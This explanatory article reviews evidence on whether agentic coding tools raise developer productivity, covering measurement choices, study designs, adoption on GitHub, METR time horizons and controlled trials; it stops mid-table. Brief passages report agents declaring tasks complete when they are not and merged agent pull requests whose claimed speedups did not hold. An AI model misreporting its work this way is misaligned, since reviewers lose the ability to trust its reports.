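# Agentic coding tools and whether their productivity gains appear outside controlled studies

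## From a code change to released software, and what productivity means at each step

An agentic coding tool, or agent, is a program in which a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) carries out a coding task over many steps. The developer states a goal, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs commands and reacts to the results. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the agent in GitHub Copilot. These tools spread from early 2025, and people have argued since then about how much more productive they make developers.

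The evidence is mixed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools. A year later, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied company records from hundreds of firms and found that agents made coding more productive, but only part of the gain showed up as more finished software.

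Some of this disagreement exists because researchers who measure "productivity" count different things at different points between a request and a working product.

### The path of one feature

Suppose users of a budgeting app want to download their spending as a spreadsheet. Someone on the team records the request as an issue, an entry in a shared list of work, and a developer takes it on. She works on a branch, a separate version of the code where her unfinished edits don't affect her colleagues' work. Every so often she saves a set of related edits, with a short description, as a commit, which the team can undo later if something goes wrong.

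When the download button works, she opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add her changes to the shared code. Automated tests then usually run to check whether the app still behaves as it should. In code review, a colleague reads the changes and may ask for corrections. Once the team accepts the pull request, someone merges it into the main version of the code.

Users don't get the button until the team packages the merged changes into a release, a version of the app with its own number and list of changes. Some users will then use the button, and others will never notice it.

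Many teams do all this on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, where each project has its own repository, a store of its files and their history. Most steps leave a dated record there, which is why so much of the research uses GitHub data. An agent can now do much of the work in the middle of the process, writing the code, running the tests and even opening the pull request, while people still make most of the decisions at the start and end.

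### What each count can and cannot tell

Software developers have long doubted that their productivity can be measured. Shore's *A Useful Productivity Measure?* cites the programmer Martin Fowler, who argued in 2003 that it could not be, and Kent Beck, who reached the same conclusion more recently. Researchers still have to count something, and each step from code change to release has a possible measure.

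The most natural measure of productivity is hours per task. If the download button takes four hours with an agent and eight without, the agent has doubled the developer's speed on that task. This measure can mislead when it is extended to a whole week. A developer might spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week coding and 28 on everything else. If an agent lets her code three times as fast, her usual work takes 32 hours, a gain of 1.25 times. She fills the spare 8 hours with charts and small tools that would have taken her 24 hours by hand. Her week's work would once have taken 64 hours, so she can truthfully report a speed gain of 1.6 times. But if nobody much needed the charts and tools, the value of her work has hardly changed.

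METR's survey distinguished speed gains, meaning how much faster a person does given tasks, from value gains, meaning how much more useful work the person produces in the same time. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times on the three questions about value. The same caution applies to time savings that researchers estimate from tool logs. METR (2026) analyzed Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimated a time savings factor of roughly 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they did with the tool. The analyst treated those figures as a soft upper bound and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

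Lines of code are easy to count but nearly worthless as a measure of output. Shore, in *Are You Getting Your Money’s Worth from AI?*, points out that, other things equal, a feature built in 1,000 lines is cheaper to maintain and less prone to bugs than the same feature in 10,000. Language models tend to write long code, so the line count goes up whether or not the app does anything new. Commit counts are somewhat better because each commit should hold a coherent change, but how often developers commit is a matter of habit, so one developer might make an edit in a single commit and another might make the same edit in eight.

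Pull request counts have the same weakness. Our developer could submit the download button as one pull request or as three, one each for the button, the file format and the tests. The second option triples her count, but users get the same button. Developers normally have fairly steady habits in how they divide their work, so a change in their count still reflects a change in pace. Shore argues that AI disrupts these habits because developers no longer oversee every change closely enough to keep pull requests consistent. He adds that people who know their manager is counting will split their work to look good. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim at it.

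The number of pull requests can also understate how much a team produces. DX, a company that sells measurements of developers' work, found in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* that the median pull request grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026, a rise of 64%. A team whose pull request count stayed flat over that year may have produced much more code, and perhaps more functionality, but the count alone can't show whether it did.

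Merged pull requests seem safer to count because somebody accepted them, though how much that acceptance means depends on the project. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that over 50% of agents' pull requests were merged with no visible review early in the period studied. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for pull requests by people. These figures cover only traces of review on the platform, which look much the same whether the reviewer read the code carefully or glanced at it.

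A merged change also may not do what its description promises. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the code from 30 merged pull requests in which agents claimed to make software faster. Eighteen achieved the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. The sample is too small, and too limited to one kind of change, to give a failure rate for agents' work in general.

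Resolved issues come closer to finished work, because an issue describes something that somebody wanted. However, issue sizes vary widely between teams, and a team that ships more bugs will later have more bug reports to resolve. Releases are closer still to what users receive, but they are rare, and their number depends on each team's habits. A team that releases on the first of every month makes twelve releases a year, however much each one contains. Where a team releases changes continuously, delivery speed (how quickly a finished, working change reaches users) is more informative than the number of releases.

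The last measure is usage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses ratings and downloads to estimate how much people use newly launched apps. These figures exclude software that companies build for themselves, and they don't distinguish an unused download from a tool somebody depends on every day.

### How researchers try to isolate the effect of the tools

Whatever they count, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the agent, because no one can observe it directly. Each study design is a different way of making that estimate.

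In a controlled trial, the researcher randomly assigns the tool to some people or tasks and not to others. With enough of them, the two groups will be alike on average in skill, difficulty and everything else, so a difference in results that is too large to be chance must come from the tool. This is the strongest design for establishing cause and effect, but only for the people and tasks that enter the trial. METR ran into this limit in a later trial, when some developers declined to work without AI or held back tasks they did not want to do without it. To address this, METR (2026) suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Trials are also expensive, and METR expects them to become more so because, as the tools improve, doing the comparison tasks without them will take more extra time.

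According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, developers who returned from the first trial worked an estimated 18% faster with AI in that later trial, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, given how much chance can affect a small sample. (The usual 95% interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95% of repeated studies.) This interval includes zero, so AI may have made no difference, but the data are also compatible with a very large speedup and don't establish "no effect". The interval accounts only for chance, so the whole range may be wrong if the tasks best suited to AI never entered the trial.

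Outside trials, the simplest approach is to compare a person or project before and after adopting the tool. This removes fixed differences, such as one developer being better than another, but not anything that changes over time. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), a study of open-source projects (those whose code anyone may read and reuse), found that average source-code commits fell from 13.4 before adoption to 4.7 after it. But when the researchers modelled the trend over time in their main group of projects, they found no reliable jump at the moment of adoption, and the decline afterwards was small enough to be chance. A project can go quiet for many reasons. Before-and-after comparisons can also overstate a tool's benefit, because developers often adopt one at the start of a busy spell, when they would have produced more anyway.

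Difference-in-differences deals with part of this by adding a comparison group. If adopters go from 10 merged pull requests a month to 15, while similar developers who have not adopted go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 3 pull requests a month. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which nobody can fully check. When adoption happens at different dates, researchers can use a "staggered" version that compares earlier adopters with later ones. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applies it to open-source projects, pairing each adopting project with similar ones. Chen and Stratton apply it to firms. The November 2026 version of their paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

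Good comparison groups are getting hard to find because developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. Demirer and colleagues therefore compare each adopter with a similar developer exactly one year earlier. They require that developer to have been active on the matching date, so that both were in a busy period. As a check, they ran the same analysis on two non-AI coding tools and found only very small effects. I would still worry that some developers adopt an agent because a big project is about to begin, and the project itself could raise their output.

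 The checks with other tools make that less likely to explain a large effect, but they cannot exclude it.

Their percentages are averages of each developer's own percentage change, so a large average can come mostly from people who were producing little before. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the pair's combined output rises by about 11%.

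Surveys are cheap, reach many kinds of workers, and let researchers ask about value, which logs don't record. But respondents must imagine a month of work without AI and quantify it. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. Survey results also depend on who responds, and about 2% of the people METR emailed for its 2026 survey did.

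### Four claims in one

When somebody says that agents raise productivity in real work, they may mean any of these:

1. Developers finish given tasks faster.
2. Teams merge more code.
3. More finished software reaches users, or reaches them sooner.
4. The result is worth more, after costs, to the people who use it or pay for it.

METR's 2025 trial tested the first. Chen and Stratton's company records bear mainly on the second and third. The fourth has the least direct evidence, and much of it is people's opinions of their own work.

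A gain at one step may not carry over to the next. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who adopted synchronous agents, which a developer watches and steers, produced 741% more lines of code and 65% more pull requests, but only 20% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, they found no increase in the total use of new apps in the first three months after launch. They attribute the smaller gain in releases to the human work that remains after the code is written.

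Developers' work can also become more valuable without raising output counts. Jellyfish, the company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, reported that an early version of their study found no significant increase in features shipped. One explanation it offers is that developers spent the time they saved on extra testing or cleaning up old code, which can be well worth doing but doesn't add features.

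Costs complicate the fourth claim further. One technology chief told Shore about a 2.1-fold productivity gain in an organisation where the heaviest users each spent $21,000 a month on AI. Shore also models a team whose agents double both its output and its maintenance costs. In that simulation, the gain disappears after five months, and the team ends up less productive than it would have been without AI.

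## How agentic coding tools differ from chat-style assistants

A chat-style assistant can write most of the code for a download button, but the developer has to paste it into the project, run it and check whether it works. An agent can do all of that itself. Both may use the same language model, but the software around it differs.

### The loop

On its own, a language model only produces text. In an agent, as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Much?*, a second program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. It gives the model a list of tools, such as "search the files" or "run a command", and the model requests one by writing the request in a fixed format. The cycle then goes like this:

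1. The harness sends the model the task, along with a record of everything so far.
2. It checks the reply for tool requests, or for a statement that the task is finished.
3. It runs the requested tools. Developers can set it to ask permission first for the risky ones.
4. If the task isn't finished, it adds the reply and the results to the record and goes back to step 1.

Suppose users of the budgeting app complain that the spreadsheet lists evening purchases under the next day. For example, groceries bought in New York at 9 p.m. on 31 January appear under 1 February. The app stores times in UTC, which is five hours ahead of New York in winter, and the export code never converts them back to local time. A colleague has already written a test that reproduces the fault. The developer gives an agent the complaint and asks it to make that test pass without breaking any others.

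The agent starts by searching for the export code and reading it. It writes a short plan to make the export function take a time zone and have the download button supply the user's. It edits those two files and runs the tests. The new test passes, but an older one fails because the app also emails people a monthly spreadsheet, and the email code calls the same function without a time zone. The agent finds the file name in the error message, edits that file too, and runs the tests again. They all pass. It returns a change to three files with a summary, and may also open a pull request.

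No one had told the agent about the monthly email, which it discovered only because an old test happened to cover it. Without that test, it would probably have stopped one file too early. The loop ends when the model replies that the task is complete, even if it isn't. This is why Robbes and colleagues consider a project's test suite so valuable to an agent.

Many projects also keep a guidance file for agents, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Developers might use it to explain how to run the tests, or to note that the app stores all times in UTC. The harness adds this file to the model's input automatically, so developers don't have to repeat themselves in every session.

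A session can repeat the loop many times. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analyzed a sample of GitHub Copilot use from June 2026 that contained 13 million sessions and 761 million model calls. Sessions averaged about 59 calls, with nearly one tool run per call, though long sessions pull up the average. Users sent comparatively few messages.

### The same bug with four kinds of tool

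Here is who does what when the developer fixes the time zone bug with each kind of tool.

| Tool | What the developer does | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Finds the cause, opens each file, starts typing the fix, accepts or rejects suggestions, runs the tests, tracks down the email problem | Suggests the next few lines |
| Chat-style assistant | Picks out the relevant code and pastes it in with the complaint, copies the answer into two files, runs the tests, pastes back the error and the email code, copies the second answer, runs the tests again | Explains the likely cause and writes the new code |
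| Synchronous agent | States the goal, reads the plan, approves or stops actions as they come, reads the finished change, opens the pull request | Searches, edits three files, runs the tests, responds to the failure |
| Asynchronous agent | Assigns the issue to the agent, works on something else, reviews the pull request, asks for corrections or merges it | All of the above without supervision, then opens the pull request |

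With a chat-style assistant, the developer does by hand the work that the harness does in an agentic tool. She chooses what the model sees, runs the code it writes and passes back any error messages. The model may diagnose the bug correctly, but it has no information about problems that appear only when the code runs until she gives it the error.

Synchronous and asynchronous agents differ mainly in when the developer can step in. Suppose an issue asks for a spreadsheet of purchases but doesn't say which time zone to use for the dates. If a user from New York buys dinner in Tokyo, the spreadsheet could give the date in either city. A developer who is watching a synchronous agent can settle the question when she reads the plan. An asynchronous agent may choose one and build the whole change on that choice before she finds out during review. A task that is handed over completely therefore needs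 a better description.

Many products can work both synchronously and asynchronously, so these terms describe how somebody uses a tool on a given task more than the tool itself. Robbes and colleagues describe a range from a developer approving every action to an agent taking a bug report and submitting a complete pull request.

### Borderline cases

Some assistants can run code in a chat window. A developer might upload the export file and the complaint, and the assistant might write a fix, test it on invented purchases, read the error and revise the fix. This is the same loop, but the assistant is working on a copy of one file. The upload doesn't include the email code, so the test can't show whether the fix breaks it. The developer still has to move the fix into the project and find the third file herself. On this task, the tool is closer to a chat-style assistant. It would be an agent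 if she connected it to the whole repository and let it make changes there, even if the screen looked the same.

Researchers distinguish agentic tools from chat assistants in different ways. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) counts only tools that are part of a code editor or a terminal (a window for typing commands) and can change code directly, and it excludes web chat interfaces. This definition sensibly leaves out ordinary chatbots, but read strictly, it would also leave out an asynchronous agent started from a web page.

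Developers can also use agents for very small edits. One developer in the survey by Huang and colleagues used them "even for one line items" that they felt confident writing themselves, because they liked a second set of eyes. An agent saves at most a few seconds of typing on such an edit, so the benefit, if any, is catching a mistake early.

Evidence on adopters can be hard to interpret because a company's logs may record both a one-line edit and a week of delegated work as "used an agent". If most adopters use agents for small edits, their average gain could be modest even if delegating whole tasks yields a large gain.

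### Less typing, more specifying and checking

Developers who use agents spend less of their time writing code and more of it describing what they want and checking the result. Checking was already a large part of the work with autocomplete. In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, cited by Robbes and colleagues, developers spent 22% of their time evaluating Copilot's suggestions and 14% writing new code. Agents increase the share of time spent checking because they produce much more to check at once.

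Huang and colleagues give the most detailed account of how professionals work with coding agents. Between August and October 2025 they watched 13 experienced developers use agents for 45 minutes each, and surveyed 99 others. They conclude that professionals keep control by planning the work and supervising the agent, rather than "vibe coding", which means trusting AI's code instead of reviewing it carefully.

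The observations mostly support this. One participant wanted to let users of his app score annotations from 1 to 4. In his prompt, he described the keys to press, where the score should appear and how to save it, then divided the work into three steps and told the agent to do only the first. Two others had plans of more than 70 steps but never let an agent carry out more than six at a time. The median participant assigned 1.8 steps per prompt.

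Nine of the 13 participants worked in areas they knew well and reviewed every change. Three worked in unfamiliar areas and let the agent lead. They didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched its behavior closely and sometimes overruled the agent, such as when it tried to install extra packages. The last participant used the agent to explain the codebase and wrote the code himself. The claim that professionals "don't vibe" is therefore a little too strong, since some of them accepted code they hadn't read and relied on checking what it did.

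The survey respondents also described which tasks suited agents:

- Simple tasks came out well (33 respondents found agents suitable and 1 unsuitable), as did repetitive ones (26 to 0) and writing tests (19 to 2).
- Complex tasks came out badly (3 to 16), as did work with old or existing code (3 to 17) and business logic or other work that needs knowledge of the field (2 to 15).
- Only 5 thought agents could produce code that needed no checking or changes, against 23 who didn't.
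- Opinion split on high-level planning (13 to 23). Some developers kept agents away from it, and others liked to argue a design through with one.

These counts come from open-ended answers, so they show what people chose to mention, not success rates. The sample also leans toward enthusiasts. The researchers emailed 4,141 GitHub users who had been active around AI projects, and 6% responded. I'd expect such a group to be too generous to agents, which makes their doubts about complex work more convincing. But they were describing the tools of 2025, and one respondent said newer models could already handle larger tasks than those of a few months before.

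#### Waiting, and running several agents

Using agents also involves waiting. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when agents complete a task successfully, they typically take a fraction of the time a person would need. For a task that would take a person two hours, that is still long enough to interrupt the developer's work. Robbes and colleagues report that developers in METR's early 2025 trial spent 9% of their time waiting for AI.

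In the Copilot data, Liu and colleagues found that agents responded quickly but then waited several minutes for the user's next message. During that gap, the developer may be reading the code, attending a meeting, or unaware that the agent has finished. These possibilities have different implications for her productivity, but they are hard to distinguish from usage logs of this kind.

While waiting for one agent, a developer can start another. Of the 99 survey respondents in the study by Huang and colleagues, 31 mentioned using more than one agent, as did 4 of the 13 people they observed. Most did it to work on several tasks in parallel, while others combined agents with different strengths. Our developer could assign the time zone bug and two other bugs to three separate agents, each on its own branch so that their edits don't conflict, and then merge the results.

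When a developer runs several agents at once, her own attention limits how much she can finish. If each bug takes her 5 minutes to describe and 15 to review, she can finish at most three an hour, however many agents she runs. She can only go faster by describing or reviewing less carefully, or by handing over bigger tasks that need less of her attention for each hour of work they replace. Overlapping tasks are also hard to time, because the same hour can include work on several of them.

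#### Work that was not worth doing before

When code takes less developer time to produce, different tasks become worth starting. For example, a script that would take a full day to write by hand and save the team half a day over the next year isn't worth writing. It becomes worthwhile if an agent can produce it with 30 minutes of the developer's attention.

The survey contains some hints of this. Twelve respondents found agents suitable for prototypes or small projects, seven found them suitable for trying out alternatives, and none disagreed on either. One mentioned "throwaway demos/experiments". Another, who is on disability, wrote that agents "let me code again". Five of the 13 people whom Huang and colleagues observed were working outside their professional field.

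That last case is quite clearly work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The others are less clear, because a developer who finds agents good for prototypes might have built the same prototypes more slowly without them. This matters for the gap between speed gains and value gains, because a prototype she would never have built by hand is probably worth less to her than the hours it would have taken.

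### How far agents have spread on GitHub

Agents often leave traces in a project's history that researchers can count, whereas autocomplete and copying from a chat window generally leave none. Robbes and colleagues looked for four kinds of trace: guidance and settings files, commits that list an agent as author or co-author, branches named in an agent's usual style (such as "copilot/fix-" and a description), and labels on pull requests. Their rules cover 63 agents. When they checked samples of about 400 files, commits and pull requests by hand, at most 2% of any sample were clear false positives.

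In February 2026 they applied these rules to 128,018 active projects on GitHub and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% had adopted agents. Only about 12% had the files, so searching for files alone would have missed nearly half of the adopters even on the lower estimate. Most of the growth had come since March 2025. Younger projects were more likely to use agents, but large and mature projects adopted them about as often as smaller ones.

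The true share could well be higher. Developers can switch off the traces, and some agents leave few. The researchers' list of projects also dates from August 2025, so it omits newer projects, which are the most likely to use agents. On the other hand, the list leaves out small and little-known projects, since each one needed at least 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars, GitHub's version of a "like". It is also weak evidence about companies' private code.

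A project can count as an adopter because of a single file or commit, so adopters may make little use of the tools. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, studied 2,361 popular repositories that had received pull requests from agents between May and July 2025. The typical repository received one or two such pull requests in those three months. In 42% of the projects, fewer than 5% of contributors had reviewed or added code to any of them. Usually one person oversaw the agent's work.

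These figures mostly cover asynchronous use in the first months after such tools appeared. A developer who works with a synchronous agent and then opens the pull request under her own name may not be counted. Use has also grown a great deal since then. The Copilot sample that Liu and colleagues studied a year later covered 3.2 million users.

### How long a task agents can complete

METR tracks the ability of agents with a measure it calls the time horizon. Its staff collect tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pay skilled people to do them against the clock. They run each model on the same tasks and fit a curve for the chance of success, p, against the time t that a person needs:

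p = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log t − a))

The numbers a and b are fitted separately for each model. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and it reaches one half where log t = a/b. That value of t is the model's 50% time horizon. METR expects a model with a two-hour horizon to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the agent itself runs.

OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On METR's original chart, the length of tasks the best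 models could complete had doubled every four months. The update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

A 16-hour horizon would mean less for a working developer than it first appears. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR also compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who has worked on the budgeting app for years might fix in an hour what takes a newcomer a day, so an agent that does that day's work saves her only an hour.

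Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for work that somebody has to rely on, and failures aren't spread evenly across tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A developer who learns which tasks fall in which group can get a success rate well above 50%.

The exact number of hours is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If METR's human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

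Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Agents do worse when success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest ones. OpenAI's models also did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to the same article.

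The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap makes the whole picture unreliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates that convert models' scores on a general index of capability into METR time horizons. At a success rate of 80%, those estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap depends partly on the conversion, which METR did not measure directly. But we should expect a large gap if real work is messier than METR's tasks, as METR warns it is.

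Even after allowing generously for all this, agents improved greatly between early 2025 and late 2026. The developers in METR's 2025 trial, who worked more slowly with AI, used tools from the start of that period.

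## What controlled trials found about the speed of single tasks

Most of the trials that timed developers with and without AI before METR's found that the tools helped. The best-known ones mainly tested autocomplete, so they are weak evidence about today's agents. But they had shaped expectations by 2025, and comparing them with METR's trial gives some idea of why AI saves time on some tasks and wastes it on others.

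### Early trials

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first controlled trials. In May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available, the researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a toy web server in JavaScript. They randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot, which was then an autocomplete tool, and 50 to work without it. The server only had to turn the text of a request into the right response, without handling real network traffic, and it was finished when it passed twelve tests that participants could read in advance. Participants earned more for finishing sooner, from $20 for more than two and a half hours up to $160 for half an hour or less.

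Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. People often quote this as "56% faster", which understates the result, since somebody who needs 56% less time works about 2.3 times as fast. But a toy web server is a nearly ideal task for a language model, which has probably seen many in its training data. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

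In the summer of 2024, Google ran a similar trial with 96 of its own engineers, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024). The engineers were given a more complex task, like one they might do at work, and the trial tested three AI features together. Those with AI were about 21% faster, and engineers who spent more of their day on code benefited more. The researchers warned that the size of the effect might not hold for other tools or in later years.

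Both trials used a task the researchers had chosen. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary work instead. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer each gave Copilot to a random selection of their developers, and the researchers analyzed the results. The experiments covered 4,867 developers.

Many of these developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders months later raised the share to 42.5%. Comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited therefore understates the tool's effect on those who used it. To correct for this, the researchers divided the difference in output by the difference in the share of users. Suppose an invitation raises the share of users by 40 percentage points and average output by 10%. The gain per user is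 then 10% divided by 0.4, or 25%, as long as the invitation affects output only by getting people to use the tool.

On this basis, Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move the estimate, was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The estimates for the separate companies were 27%, 18% and 54%, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. Accenture abandoned a second experiment after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. Its estimate, a 39% fall, was too noisy to mean much. Including it lowers the pooled gain to 21%.

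This measure of throughput has the usual weakness that developers can split the same work into more pieces. Cui and colleagues argue that the size of a pull request tends to stay stable within a company, a reasonable assumption for autocomplete in 2023. The evidence on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests from Copilot users, while at Accenture the share of successful builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) fell by 17%.

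### METR's early-2025 trial

METR wanted to time real work without relying on output counts. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes its trial of 16 developers working on large open-source projects they already knew well. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for accepting changes. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

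Each issue went through the same steps:

1. The developer put a real issue on her list, splitting it up if it would take more than about two hours.
2. She forecast how long it would take her with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether she could use AI on it.
4. She did the work, usually while recording her screen, then submitted a pull request and made any changes the reviewer wanted.
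5. She reported the time she had spent, both before and after the review.

The list of issues was fixed before the coin flip, so writing longer code or splitting a change into more pull requests could not improve the result. Each issue was the same whichever way the coin landed, and only the time to finish it could change.

On issues where AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with autocomplete, chat and an agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They used the agent on 55% of these issues and the chat on 48%, so the trial partly tested synchronous agents, though very early ones. The developers did most of the work in February and March 2025. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates the release of Cursor's agent to November 2024 and that of Claude Code to February 2025.

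#### The result

The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The issues with AI allowed took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The researchers got this estimate by fitting the following equation to the data:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + error

T is the time an issue took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown means that β was about 0.17. The equation includes F because the issues randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be slightly harder. Developers expected those issues to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, and the others 106. Without this correction, the estimated slowdown would have been 34%.

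The developers reported their own times, but this doesn't seem to have caused the slowdown. For the tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured from the recordings and 24% when measured from the developers' reports.

The study included only 16 developers, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. One alternative method, which allows for the chance that a different 16 would have behaved differently, gave a somewhat wider interval. The evidence that AI slowed these developers at all is therefore weaker than the evidence that it didn't give them the large speedup they expected.

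#### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Their issues actually took about 19% longer with AI. METR also described the trial to outside experts, whose predictions were less accurate than the developers'. The 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction, and the 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

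The developers were wrong about AI's average effect on their speed, but they could predict some differences between issues. Issues that they expected to take longer usually did, with or without AI. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since the slowdown disappeared on the issues where they predicted the largest time savings.

Participants in the 2022 Copilot trial made the opposite mistake. When Peng and colleagues asked how much more productive Copilot had made them, the average answer was 35%, well below the measured gain. The group without Copilot, who had seen only a one-minute video of it, also guessed 35%. In METR's trial, too, participants' estimate after weeks of use was almost the same as their forecast. People in both trials seem to have mostly reported their general opinion of AI, and using it seems to have taught them little about its effect on their speed.

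#### Why AI may have slowed them

Since the developers could always choose to work without AI, permission to use it should never have made them slower. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found some support for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it cost them time. Quentin Anthony, one of the participants, later advised people to set firm limits on the time they spend with a model, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025).
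- They knew the code very well. AI slowed them more on types of task they had done before, and less on tasks where they would have needed to look things up. One developer estimated that AI had saved him three hours the first time he worked with a particular feature of Git, the system that tracks changes to code.
- The projects were large and old, and developers found that the AI made stray edits in other parts of them.
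- The output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one lost at least an hour on an issue before throwing the AI's work away and starting again. Three quarters of them read every line the AI wrote, and 56% often had to make major changes.
- Much of what they knew about the project existed only in their heads. A developer might remember that one odd line has to stay because old data depends on it, but the model had no way to find out.

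The screen recordings fit this account. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it (about 4% of their time), and reviewing and cleaning up its output (about 9%).

It is less clear whether practice would have helped. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and the only one who reported more than 50 hours of experience with it seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and the combined gain for the two developers is roughly zero.

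The developers may also have done more than the issue required. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. But the slowdown was smaller among developers who said AI had led them to expand their issues, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained it. Some developers may also have accepted slower work because it was easier. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial ended.

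The researchers found evidence against several mundane explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the result. Developers broke the rule against using AI in only 3 of the 54 recordings where it applied. Excluding developers who left some of their issues unfinished barely changed the result.

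These results don't show that AI slowed developers in general, and Becker and colleagues don't claim that it did. About a quarter of the developers in the trial seem to have worked faster with AI. The researchers thought that developers starting a small new project or working in unfamiliar code might well see a large speedup.

### The pattern across studies

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined 16 estimates from 14 studies of productivity, including all four trials above. Ten of the studies were randomized. Because some measured minutes and others commits or lines of code, the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g:

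g = J × (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

A positive g always means higher productivity. The standard deviation describes how much results vary from one person or task to another, and J is a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation of task times is about 60 minutes, a g of 0.33 means that AI saves about 20 minutes.

The pooled estimate was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. The setting made a large difference:

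| Setting | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
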